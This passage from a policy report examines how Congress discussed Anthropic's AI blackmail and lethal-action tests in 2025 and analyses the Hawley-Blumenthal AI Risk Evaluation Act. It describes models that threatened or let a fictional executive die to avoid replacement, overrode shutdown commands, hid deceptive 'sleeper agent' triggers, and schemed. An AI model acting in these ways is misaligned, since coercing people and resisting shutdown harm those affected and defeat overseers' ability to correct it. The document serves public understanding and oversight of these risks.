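The question recognisably describes the lethal-action test but leaves out most of what a listener would need to interpret it. Each model played the role of Alex in turn, and whether Alex killed Kyle depended on the model. Krishnamoorthi called the test an experiment, but he also called Kyle "a human being" and never said that Kyle was fictional. Someone who saw only a clip of the exchange might not have realised that no real person was in danger.

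His phrase "essentially, kill" is more defensible than it might sound, because the model had to cancel an alert that was about to summon help. "Let Kyle die" wrongly suggests that the model only had to stand by.

Clark could have corrected most of this in a sentence or two by saying that the test was a simulation and that Kyle died in 0% to 94% of runs, depending on the model. His answer was true but vague, and when pressed for a yes or no, he gave an unqualified confirmation. The five-minute format is partly to blame, as is Clark's decision to leave the lethal-action test out of his spoken and written testimony. As a result, the committee heard only Krishnamoorthi's version.

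Krishnamoorthi didn't link the experiment to the AGI Safety Act. During his questions he promoted a different bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, which he and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced that day to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. He argued for it on the grounds that DeepSeek stores its users' data in China.

### Dunn asks whether to worry

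Dunn had come across the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter on AI. He first said of the model, "I think it was ChatGPT 4, Claude". It was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4; ChatGPT is a product of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Dunn probably combined the two names by mistake, and he called the model Claude from then on.

Dunn also got other details wrong. He called the target the "chief engineer", but the target was an engineer in the system card and an executive in the June study. He quoted a line saying that the model tried to avoid being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary", but the main blackmail test contained no instruction to accept being turned off. The line fits Palisade Research's shutdown experiments much better, so he may have merged two stories. He also complained, reasonably, that the model made no effort to check whether its damaging information was true, although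 it had little except a company inbox to check with.

He stressed that this was an experiment, which Krishnamoorthi had mentioned only in passing. He then said it disturbed him that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and asked whether he should be worried, "and if not, why not?"

Clark told him that he shouldn't be, because AI companies do this safety research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with government bodies such as CAISI. He suggested that Congress make sure American companies keep publishing and that somebody study Chinese models for the same behaviour.

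This is a weak answer to Dunn's question. Publication helps outsiders learn about a problem, and Dunn's question depended on it, but it does not stop a model from misusing anyone's data. In Anthropic's study, even an explicit ban did not fully stop the blackmail. Publication was also voluntary. Later that morning, Clark told another member that the voluntary agreements with CAISI rested on testing for some cyberattacks and for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He did not mention blackmail or resistance to replacement.

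Clark could have given Dunn better reasons not to worry. Nobody knew of a real case, as Clark had said in his opening statement, and a business can limit what an AI agent is allowed to do or have a person check its messages. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Dunn had no need to worry for the time being but noted that Clark's answer did not explain why.

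Clark also said that Americans would find out about such behaviour in American models but "you won't know about it if it occurs in Chinese models". However, Anthropic had just published results for models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba in the same study. He may have meant models that Chinese developers do not release, and his claim would be reasonable for those.

Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark described Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models trained to seem harmless until a trigger phrase sets off other behaviour, such as writing insecure code. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a single model for this. Within two questions, the discussion had moved from an American model misbehaving on its own to Chinese sabotage. Sleeper agents are a real risk, but a different one,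 because someone has to plant them deliberately, whereas nobody set out to train Claude to blackmail people.

"I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. He proposed no measure and next asked Mahnken what mistakes Congress might make. Mahnken named overregulation and leaving everything to the free market.

### Moran and AI that builds its own successor

A question from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, led Clark back to the tests, though Moran had not mentioned them. Moran expected that AI systems would soon carry out their own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked how the United States could make the best use of this while keeping Chinese systems from gaining the same ability.

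Clark said that the intelligence agencies urgently needed resources to find out how advanced Chinese systems were, and that the government should work with American companies to study the risks. As an illustration, he said that "you wouldn't want an AI system that very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its own successor.

This was the most interesting use of the results at the hearing, because it explained why behaviour in an artificial office scenario might matter later. A company that finds its email agent blackmailing people can switch it off and install another. But if the misbehaving system is helping to design its replacement, it might pass on the same tendency or sabotage the work, and people might not notice. The experiments did not test this, because the model in them was about to be replaced but had no role in choosing or designing its replacement. No measurement supports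 "very occasionally" either, since the published rates inside the scenario were far higher and nobody had measured the rates outside it.

Clark finished by saying that without work on these safety issues "you will lose the race". Zvi was undecided about whether the blackmail example addressed the main point of Moran's question.

Moran also asked what red line the Chinese must not be allowed to cross. Beall answered that AI systems "are not really built. They are grown", and that the danger starts when a system can take over its own development. At that point, he said, the government has to be involved in testing. His red line applied to any country that built such a system, including the United States. Moran said he absolutely agreed that the line was critical, compared it to the days when America established itself as a superpower, and repeated that the country had to win the race.

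### Proposals for testing

Beall had made the most specific proposal about loss of control before Clark spoke. In his opening statement, he urged Congress to set up "a classified test and evaluation program" to measure the risks of people losing control of AI systems and of someone turning those systems into weapons. He argued that Congress needed the data to make informed choices for the public as AI became more powerful.

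He gave no evidence from the blackmail tests, and did not say which agency would run the programme or whether companies would have to take part. His written statement, Beall (2025), does not contain the proposal. It focuses on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and suggests that the United States may eventually need a treaty with China about it. No member asked him about the classified programme. The programme was probably the closest thing the committee heard that morning to the testing bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the Senate three months later.

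Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, came closest to asking for a legal requirement. He noted that testing at CAISI was voluntary and asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require at least minimal third-party verification, even if only to check that a company had met its own standards.

Clark thought it was too early to say whether testing should be mandatory. He said companies, CAISI, and the intelligence and defence agencies first had to design tests they all agreed on, ideally within a year, and could then consider whether a voluntary system was enough. But he had also told the committee that powerful AI could arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. That schedule would leave Congress about six months to decide whether to require the tests and then pass a law, which is very little time for Congress.

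Zvi was exasperated by this reply and thought the answer should have been yes, because a government can start building a testing regime before it knows exactly what the tests will be. He seems right about the version Khanna described, since checking a company against its own published standards doesn't require an agreed national test. Clark's caution makes more sense for a compulsory test of particular behaviours, such as the blackmail scenario, because companies could train their models to pass it.

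Clark was similarly hesitant in written testimony, arguing that because sleeper agents are hard to detect, there is "a need for trust in AI model developers". The same difficulty could equally justify having outsiders inspect how developers train their models.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked Clark whether he was worried about cuts to NIST, which houses CAISI. She said NIST faced a workforce cut of up to 20% and more than $325 million in funding reductions. Clark praised NIST's work on standards and encouraged Congress to "look closely" at which parts of government could help industry. Tokuda, not Clark, said this meant he must oppose massive cuts.

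She then raised loss of control more directly than any other member. She asked whether China or Russia could lose control of their own AI systems, and whether such a loss in any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers. She referred to Beall's testimony and to the failings of existing models, which "hallucinate, exhibit bias, and behave unpredictably", but did not cite the blackmail or lethal-action tests.

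*Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), Clark's written follow-up of 10 September, contains no answer to Tokuda. It responds to Seth Moulton of Massachusetts and Haley Stevens of Michigan, both Democrats. Clark asked Congress to authorize CAISI permanently and to give the government more technical staff and better access to classified computing for its tests. This time he justified these requests entirely on national security grounds, with biological weapons and Chinese models as his main examples. In June he had also wanted CAISI to test for risks like blackmail, but neither he nor the members who questioned him mentioned blackmail in the follow-up.

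### The state-law moratorium

Two members asked the witnesses about the moratorium on state AI laws, which was part of the budget bill the Senate was then close to voting on.

Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back against China. Mahnken said he would need more details, but worried that people spent too much time on what could go wrong. Beall said thousands of state bills would certainly slow companies down, but polls showed that the public wanted safeguards, and the ideal would be federal rules combined with preemption of state laws. He warned that an accident could provoke regulatory overreaction, as he believed had happened to nuclear power. Clark agreed that there "must be a Federal solution" and suggested basing it on transparency and on stronger safety and security at AI companies.

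Moulton then argued that Congress was 20 years late in regulating social media and could learn from what the states tried with AI. He noticed Clark nodding and invited him to comment. Clark said that a federal framework would be ideal, but that without one "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level". Moulton hoped this would influence his colleagues' votes.

Clark's two answers are consistent, though their emphasis shifted with the questioner. Neither LaHood nor Moulton mentioned the test results, nor did any witness in this part of the hearing. Nobody made the obvious argument that no federal law required developers to test for this kind of behaviour and that the moratorium would have kept the states from requiring it. Six days later the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from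 big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that the Republicans who opposed the moratorium were concerned about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

### What the other members asked about

Of the 16 members present, all except Carlos Gimenez and Greg Stanton spoke. The table lists the main subjects each speaker raised, in the order of their questions.

| Member | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | DeepSeek, chip sales, AGI, **lethal-action test** |
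| Moolenaar (R) | Chip smuggling, lessons of the Cold War, skilled immigration |
| Carson (D) | AI propaganda |
| LaHood (R) | State-law moratorium |
| Dunn (R) | **Blackmail test**, sleeper agents, mistakes Congress might make |
| Moulton (D) | State laws, international rules for military AI |
| Johnson (R) | Location of data centres, safety versus speed |
| Torres (D) | Chinese chipmaking, energy supply, export controls |
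| Hinson (R) | Work with allies, conflicts of interest at Anthropic, espionage |
| Brown (D) | Effects on workers |
| Nunn (R) | Cyberattacks, Chinese AI exports, government use of AI |
| Tokuda (D) | Agency budgets, infrastructure costs, loss of control |
| Moran (R) | Electricity, AI that does AI research |
| Khanna (D) | Mandatory third-party checks, jobs |

Most of the bills that members promoted by name were about China. Besides the No Adversarial AI Act, Moolenaar argued for his Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, mentioned his AI PLAN Act, on a government-wide AI strategy. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, attacked the budget bill for cutting clean energy tax credits when AI companies needed more electricity. Members mentioned only one bill aimed at AI escaping human control, the AGI Safety Act, which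 Krishnamoorthi had not yet introduced.

Khanna's question and Tokuda's defence of NIST both concerned measures that could have led to more testing of the kind Anthropic had done, but neither member used the results to argue for those measures. In terms of the four ways Congress can use evidence, the two members who cited the tests only mentioned them, while a witness offered them as a reason for a policy.

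### How observers read the hearing

Several AI policy observers saw the hearing as a turning point. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* found that members showed an awareness of the risks "that would have been unthinkable just months ago". Its examples included the AGI Safety Act, Tokuda's question and Moulton's call for an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted by Zvi, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history".

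Zvi was less impressed. He thought most of the talk was rhetoric that assumed beating China was what mattered. He also criticized Clark for repeatedly holding back from telling members how serious Anthropic believed the dangers were. But he thought some of the questions were excellent, and he called the state of the debate "a start."

These accounts disagree less than their tone suggests. Wildeford and Transformer found it notable that members of both parties said such things at all. Zvi looked at how the committee divided its 100 minutes, and the transcript supports his account of that division.

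One of the quotations behind the optimistic reading also looks weaker in context. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that what members had heard had probably "scared the hell out of" many of them, and that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. Transformer quoted both remarks, and Future Perfect's *The One Big Beautiful Bill is one big disaster for AI* (2025) quoted the second as a sign of concern about advanced AI. But Johnson's alarm was largely about China. In his next few sentences, he talked about the global crisis that could follow if America lost the race, said "We have got to win," and asked about data centres outside the United States. He later asked whether too much attention to safety might slow the country down.

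Tokuda is a much better example of a member taking loss of control seriously, since she explicitly included American systems. She raised the subject through Beall's testimony and Krishnamoorthi through a film, and neither used the test results. The optimists also gave the tests little weight. Transformer gave Dunn's question one sentence and listed the Anthropic study among the week's miscellaneous links. The hearing is decent evidence that some members had begun to worry about losing control of AI, but weak evidence that the experiments caused that worry.

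Two days after the hearing, Abby Babby (2025) published *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, a forum post for people who brief policymakers. It argued that members of Congress already knew AI was a big deal and that the next question was what America should do about it. One reader replied that somebody now had to design practical policies.

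## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025

On 29 September 2025, three months after the House hearing, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make federal testing of AI models compulsory. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut co-sponsored it. The bill covers AI systems that resist shutdown or deceive the people running them, but most of its design is older than the blackmail tests, and the senators did not present it as a response to them.

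### What the bill would have required

The bill applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips running nonstop, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. The bill therefore covers only very large models. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which requires the same steps as passing a bill.

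The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use to take part in a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. They would also have to give the department any material it needed for the programme and requested, which could include the system's code, training data and weights. The request for weights is the most intrusive, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model.

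A developer could not deploy the system until it had met both duties. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the company access to the system, including by publishing the model for download. The bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A developer that refused to take part would be fined even if it released nothing.

The Energy Department would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up the programme. Within 360 days it would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, which it would update at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill sets no separate start date for developers' duties, so developers would apparently have to join a programme that might not exist for the first three months.

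The department would run standardized tests, some of them classified. It would also use red teams, groups of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and arrange outside assessments where feasible. It would give each developer a formal report on the risks found. The department would also have to judge whether AI was approaching "artificial superintelligence", which the bill defines roughly as an AI that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself to escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". It could not take over a company without further legal authority.

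The bill sets no safety criteria or pass mark, and no provision lets the department reject a model because of its test results. If Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed someone in every run of a federal test, Anthropic could still have released it, provided the company had taken part and handed over what the department asked for. Any minimum standard would have to come later. The plan for permanent oversight must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Some early coverage made the bill sound stricter than it was. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria".

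The bill also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out. This is a serious gap because the red teams are supposed to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and such people are expensive to hire.

### Incidents, scheming and loss of control

The programme's main task would be to collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill defines this as an incident that involves at least one of the following:

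- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other enemy will turn AI into a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming behaviour
- an attempt at any of these.

The bill lists seven forms of "loss-of-control scenario", including a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" and one that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". It defines "scheming behavior" as "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators". Its two examples are hiding the system's capabilities and goals, and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

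The bill's definition of loss of control is much broader than the usual one, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. It arguably covers a chatbot that writes 150 words when its user asked for 100, because the chatbot has behaved contrary to its instructions. The bill sets no penalty for an incident, so developers would not be fined for trivial errors. But the department would have to decide which of the many possible failures were worth measuring.

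### Applying the definitions to the blackmail test

The table compares the main June version of the blackmail test, in which a model could threaten an executive to avoid being replaced, with the seven forms of loss of control. The wording of the seven forms is shortened.

| Form of losing control | Does the blackmail test fit? |
|---|---|
| Acting against instructions or programming | Unclear in the main version, which had no instruction against blackmail. Yes in the runs where the model ignored an explicit ban. |
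| Breaking rules set by designers or operators | Yes under the explicit ban. Otherwise it depends on whether safety training counts as a rule. |
| Changing rules or safety constraints without permission | No. The model only sent emails. |
| Operating beyond the intended scope | Probably. The company wanted an email assistant, and threatening staff was no part of that job. |
| Pursuing unintended goals | It depends on the version of the test. |
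| Subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms | Arguably, as an attempt. |
| Other unpredictable behaviour harmful to humanity | No. The target was one fictional man, and several models threatened him in most runs. |

The clause on unintended goals fits poorly where the fictional company gave the model a goal and later abandoned it, because a model that blackmailed the executive could have been pursuing what its operators originally intended. The clause fits better where the replacement would have had the same goals, because the blackmail then mainly protected the model's own continued operation, which nobody had asked it to protect.

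The test fits most naturally under the clause on shutdown, though imperfectly. "Shutdown mechanism" suggests a switch or a piece of software, but the model pressured the person who was going to use it rather than tampering with it. A regulator could reasonably treat the planned wipe and the executive's power to order it as a single mechanism, since frightening him into cancelling the wipe would work as well as disabling the software. The clause covers a system that "subverts" a mechanism, while the researchers counted threats whether or not the executive would have given in. However, the bill also treats an attempt as an adverse incident. Palisade Research's experiments, in which models overrode a shutdown command, fit the clause directly.

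Open blackmail is much harder to describe as scheming, because the model did not deceive the executive. It told him what it wanted and what it would do if he refused. The bill lists attempts to subvert shutdown as an example of scheming, but the more natural reading is that such an attempt must be deceptive, because the phrase "including by" introduces ways of deceiving people. Someone could still argue that an open attempt counts. The model also offered to keep the affair secret if the executive cooperated, which could be called deceiving the rest of the company. But an offer to conceal something later is a weak basis for calling the threat itself deceptive. Apollo Research's finding that an early version of Claude Opus 4 strategically deceived people is a far better match.

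It is also doubtful that a simulated threat is an "incident". The bill does not define the word, which normally refers to something that happened, and nobody was blackmailed in the simulation. But the bill also uses the word "scenario" for loss of control, and a scenario can be imaginary. The answer would rarely matter, because nobody would have to report an incident or pay a fine for one. The department would run tests to learn how likely real incidents were, so it could use a simulated blackmail attempt as evidence without calling it an incident.

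The likelihoods the bill calls for would be harder to estimate, because blackmail rates from contrived scenarios cannot supply them. To estimate how often a model would blackmail people in ordinary use, the department would need to know how often businesses put models in similar situations and what they allow the models to do. The bill gives the department access to the models and their training data but does not provide for collecting information about everyday use. The department could probably establish that a model is capable of blackmail, and under what conditions, but its estimate of the likelihood would be little better than a guess.

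The provision for classified and blind testing is useful because developers can train a model to pass a familiar test, as Anthropic's later research showed, but find it harder to train for a test they have never seen. This protection would weaken over time, because the department would have to report the results to developers, and detailed reports would reveal something about the tests.

Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure whether the bill would have covered Claude Opus 4, because the company has not published how much computing power it used to train the model. Computing power may also be a poor guide to behaviour such as blackmail. Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive about as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* objected that better algorithms can make models more capable without a matching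 increase in computing power, so some risky systems might fall below the threshold. The threshold's advantage is that a developer can work out whether a model is covered before anyone tests it.

### Where the bill came from

The bill therefore covers some of the behaviour Anthropic reported, but nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic's results are the reason. The text does not mention any company, model or experiment. Its opening declaration describes AI as advancing towards human-level abilities and lists risks to national security, public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets.

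The sponsors did not mention the tests in their statements either. In a press release from his office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley complained that the risks of Big Tech's products were growing "unchecked and underreported". He wanted to defend national security, civil liberties and labour protections. Blumenthal accused companies of rushing out products that "often lack basic due diligence and testing", and wanted a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither mentioned AI deceiving people, resisting shutdown or escaping control. Hawley's post on X, as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, was about American jobs.

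A memo about the bill came closer to the subject. The extracts in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* mention collecting data on "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries", but they don't mention any experiment. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, records no floor debate on the bill and no introductory remarks by its sponsor, though it notes such remarks for another bill, the Kids Online Safety Act.

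The sponsors' omission of the blackmail tests suggests that they did not see the bill mainly as a response to those results. A politician who wants compulsory testing would normally use a story about an AI blackmailing its boss. However, the sponsors may well have known about the tests, which had been in the news all summer, and chosen to talk about jobs because voters care more about them.

The senators had wanted a similar bill for two years. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that they announced a framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023 and that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year. Blumenthal then chaired a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican.

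The framework, available from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, proposed that companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To get one, they would have to test models before deployment and maintain programmes for risk management and "adverse incident reporting". The body could audit companies and would report on AI's economic effects, including on employment. Anthropic published the Claude Opus 4 results 20 months later, so those results cannot be the reason the two senators wanted compulsory rules for powerful models.

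The 2025 bill is milder than the framework in one important way, because it has no licensing scheme and only orders the Energy Department to recommend licensing requirements to Congress. It is also narrower, because the framework covered transparency, children's safety, legal liability and high-risk uses such as facial recognition. But the bill gives prominence to loss of control, scheming and superintelligence, which the framework did not mention. If the blackmail tests influenced the bill's text, they most likely influenced these additions.

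Beall's request at the June hearing for a classified testing programme is one possible source. He describes its purpose as "measuring loss of control risk and weaponization risk" in the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The table compares his proposal with the framework and the bill.

| | 2023 framework | Beall, June 2025 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the testing | Developers, under the eye of an independent body | A federal programme, with no agency named | The Energy Department |
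| Classified tests | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| AI as a weapon | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory for developers | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Effects on jobs | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

The bill's stated purpose, to give Congress "empirical data" for its decisions about oversight, also resembles Beall's aim of having the programme supply Congress with data. The bill looks very much like the senators' old demand for compulsory rules combined with the programme Beall described. That does not show that he helped to write it, since both he and the senators' staff could have picked up the same ideas from other people working on AI policy. In any case, he had not based his request on the blackmail tests, so even if he influenced the bill, that would not link the tests to it.

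The bill's definition of scheming includes the phrase "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". Apollo Research's December 2024 study of scheming described it as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while "hiding their true capabilities and objectives". The drafters probably took the phrase from Apollo's paper or from someone quoting it. This is decent evidence that research on deceptive AI influenced the bill, but Apollo's study was published five months before Anthropic's blackmail results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used the bill's training threshold, in almost the same words.

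The bill's definitions also do not deal with threats, coercion or the use of people's private information, which were the new elements of the blackmail tests. This is why an openly threatening email fits the scheming clause so badly. If the drafters had been working from Anthropic's study, they would probably have mentioned AI systems that threaten people. The summer's headlines could still have influenced the references to shutdown, but researchers had worried about AI resisting shutdown long before 2025.

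### The case for the bill

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the bill on the day it was introduced. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, who argued that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about federal oversight. The argument is effective against companies that make such predictions to investors and then tell legislators that existing law is enough. It is less persuasive to people who think the companies are exaggerating, and it doesn't explain why this bill is the right form of oversight.

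The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, defended the bill more fully. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a blog post giving its author's own views, argued that the government cannot respond sensibly to dangerous AI unless it knows what companies have built. It said compulsory disclosure would provide that knowledge and the testing programme would build the technical skill to use it. The post also praised the reference to nationalization as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously.

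The best argument for the bill seems to be that companies can keep worrying test results to themselves. Anthropic chose to publish its blackmail results, but another company could have withheld similar ones. Under S. 2938, the government could at least look for them. This argument doesn't require believing that catastrophe is likely, because finding out that a model is safe would also be useful.

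The MIRI post identified two gaps. It recommended that the plan for permanent oversight address how the United States could be sure other countries were not building superintelligence, probably through international agreements. It also recommended that developers disclose information before training a model or using it inside the company, because a sufficiently powerful system could be dangerous before its public release.

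The bill may regulate training a little more than this criticism suggests. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start training a covered system, and developers must hand over material on request whether or not they deploy the system. But a covered system is one that "was trained" past the threshold, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to give the department anything until the model passed that threshold. The bill does not stop a company from using an untested model internally. This omission is significant because Clark warned in June about an AI system prone to blackmail designing its own successor, and most of that work would take place inside the company.

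### The case against it

The libertarian magazine Reason objected that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products that they could otherwise spend on keeping America ahead in AI, and that Hawley exaggerated the near-term threat to jobs. The objection about expense is stronger, since the case for testing does not depend on mass unemployment. But large developers already test their models and have the code, data and weights the department could request. Delay and the risk of theft would probably be bigger problems, because every additional copy of a model's weights is another target for foreign spies. The Energy Department is better prepared to prevent theft than most agencies, since it guards nuclear weapons secrets.

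Fear of losing to China is a weaker argument against this bill than against AI rules in general, because the ban covers foreign as well as interstate commerce. A Chinese company offering a large enough model to American customers would apparently have to comply too. But the law would be hard to enforce against a company with no American offices, and a model that anyone can download is almost impossible to recall.

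Reason quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The department could not reject a model for failing a test, so this is wrong if taken literally. But the bill does not define "participate", or specify whether a developer could release a model during testing or how long the department could take. An official could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, and a developer that released the model anyway would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day. Ball's warning is therefore a reasonable description of what might happen. Congress could address much of this problem by defining participation and setting a deadline for each evaluation.

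Chemical Facility Security News, a blog about industrial security rules, called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. The sponsors probably would not have denied that it would lead to regulation, since their bill required the department to recommend a permanent system within a year. Congress would still have to pass another law to create that system. Opponents of federal AI regulation therefore have good reason to oppose the bill, though its purpose is clear from its text.

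Other critics thought testing was not enough. Biometric Update quoted Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who wanted the government to combine tests before release with reports of harm afterwards, so that it could learn from problems the tests missed. The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" at length but does not require anyone to report one, although the senators' own 2023 framework had called for incident reporting. Mandatory reports would also have given the department some of the real-world information it would need to estimate how likely incidents were.

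Biometric Update considered the nationalization clause perhaps the most controversial part of the bill. It also expected industry and civil-liberties groups to question the choice of the Energy Department. The department had powerful supercomputers and experience in national security research, but it was an unusual choice to oversee a condition on the sale of commercial software. The choice also bypassed CAISI, which Clark had asked Congress to strengthen.

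The bill went against the general direction of Trump administration policy. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted it with the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which put innovation and removing barriers ahead of guardrails. There was more agreement about testing itself. MeriTalk noted that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, had made standardized AI assessments a priority. The dispute was mainly about whether the government should be able to require companies to take part.

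Anthropic's public position was somewhere between the two sides. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they test them and publish their plans for reducing risks before release, as Biometric Update reported. He had not endorsed S. 2938. His proposal would have required other companies to be more open, as Anthropic had been about its blackmail test results, but left them in charge of their own tests.

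Neither the bill's supporters nor its opponents mentioned the blackmail results, although the first had come out four months earlier and the blackmail test was the best-known test for dangerous AI behaviour. Carson and the MIRI post could have used the results to show why the government should test for scheming and loss of control, and Reason could have attacked them as contrived.

Reason wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass as written. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, on which neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sat. It later gained one more co-sponsor, a Tennessee Republican who, according to LegisLetter, was the only one of the committee's 28 members to sign on.

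## Other hearings, letters, statements and bills in 2025

Members of Congress kept talking about the dangers of AI after the June hearing. In several hearings, letters and articles where the blackmail tests would have been useful to them, they instead talked about children harmed by chatbots, lost jobs, fraud and Chinese hackers. There is no confirmed case of a member citing the tests in 2025 outside the June hearing, but a passing reference would be easy to miss among the speeches, posts and press releases of 535 members and their offices.

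### The September hearing on the future of AI

On 17 September, a House Oversight subcommittee held a general hearing on the future of AI, chaired by Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican. All six members present asked questions. According to the transcript in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), nobody cited the blackmail or shutdown tests, although the discussion came close to them more than once.

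Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, was the witness most concerned about advanced AI. His evidence was about how capable models were becoming, not how they behaved. He cited the research group METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI agents can perform doubles roughly every four to seven months. He cited Clark's June testimony only for its forecast of when transformative AI could arrive.

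Mace asked Hammond what worried him most about AI that could create its own AI. "That we lose control in some manner," he said, either over the systems themselves or because powerful capabilities would spread faster than institutions could adapt. Mace then suggested that AI might hack every power grid at once, rather than raising the obvious example of a model that had blackmailed someone to avoid replacement. Hammond agreed that there would be attacks on infrastructure and added the example of a student breaking into a school's computers. Neither returned to the risk of losing control of the AI itself.

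Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how people could give an AI values when they cannot agree on what free speech means. Hammond called this an unsolved problem. He said chatbots adopt whatever values a user gives them, and that researchers still had to find out how to make more independent systems follow human values reliably. Burlison then turned to privacy, worrying that an AI could "devour as much information about you as possible and weaponize that against you". Models did roughly this with the executive's affair in Anthropic's test, but Burlison's example was the strangers who phone him every day wanting to buy his rental homes. He wanted tighter federal control of personal data.

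Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked Hammond what regulation would be responsible. Hammond recommended that the government monitor the most advanced models, fund research into controlling AI and understanding how it works, and protect America's lead in chips. He said companies were underinvesting in this research. He cited no experiments, though the blackmail study would have supported him, since models had ignored a direct instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage. He did not ask for compulsory testing. When S. 2938 proposed it 12 days later, his colleague Dean Ball attacked the bill.

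Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, was sceptical about existential threats from AI "simply because we just do not know enough". Nobody at the hearing pointed out that this lack of knowledge is also a reason to run more experiments. Turner Lee wanted human oversight and independent audits of automated decisions.

Members spent much of the hearing on jobs, energy and competition with China. Shontel Brown of Ohio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had also attended the June hearing and asked about workers at both hearings. Crane recalled one of the "AI titans" predicting that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, which matches a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Members seem to have found his forecast easier to use than his company's experiment, probably because their constituents already worry about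 jobs.

### Children and chatbots

Reports of chatbots harming children drew a more concrete response. After Reuters revealed that Meta let its chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children, a group of senators including Hawley, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Katie Britt of Alabama wrote to the company's chief executive. They wanted Meta to stop targeting advertisements at minors, refer troubled users to mental health services and study how chatbots affect children's development, according to *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*, from Schatz's office.

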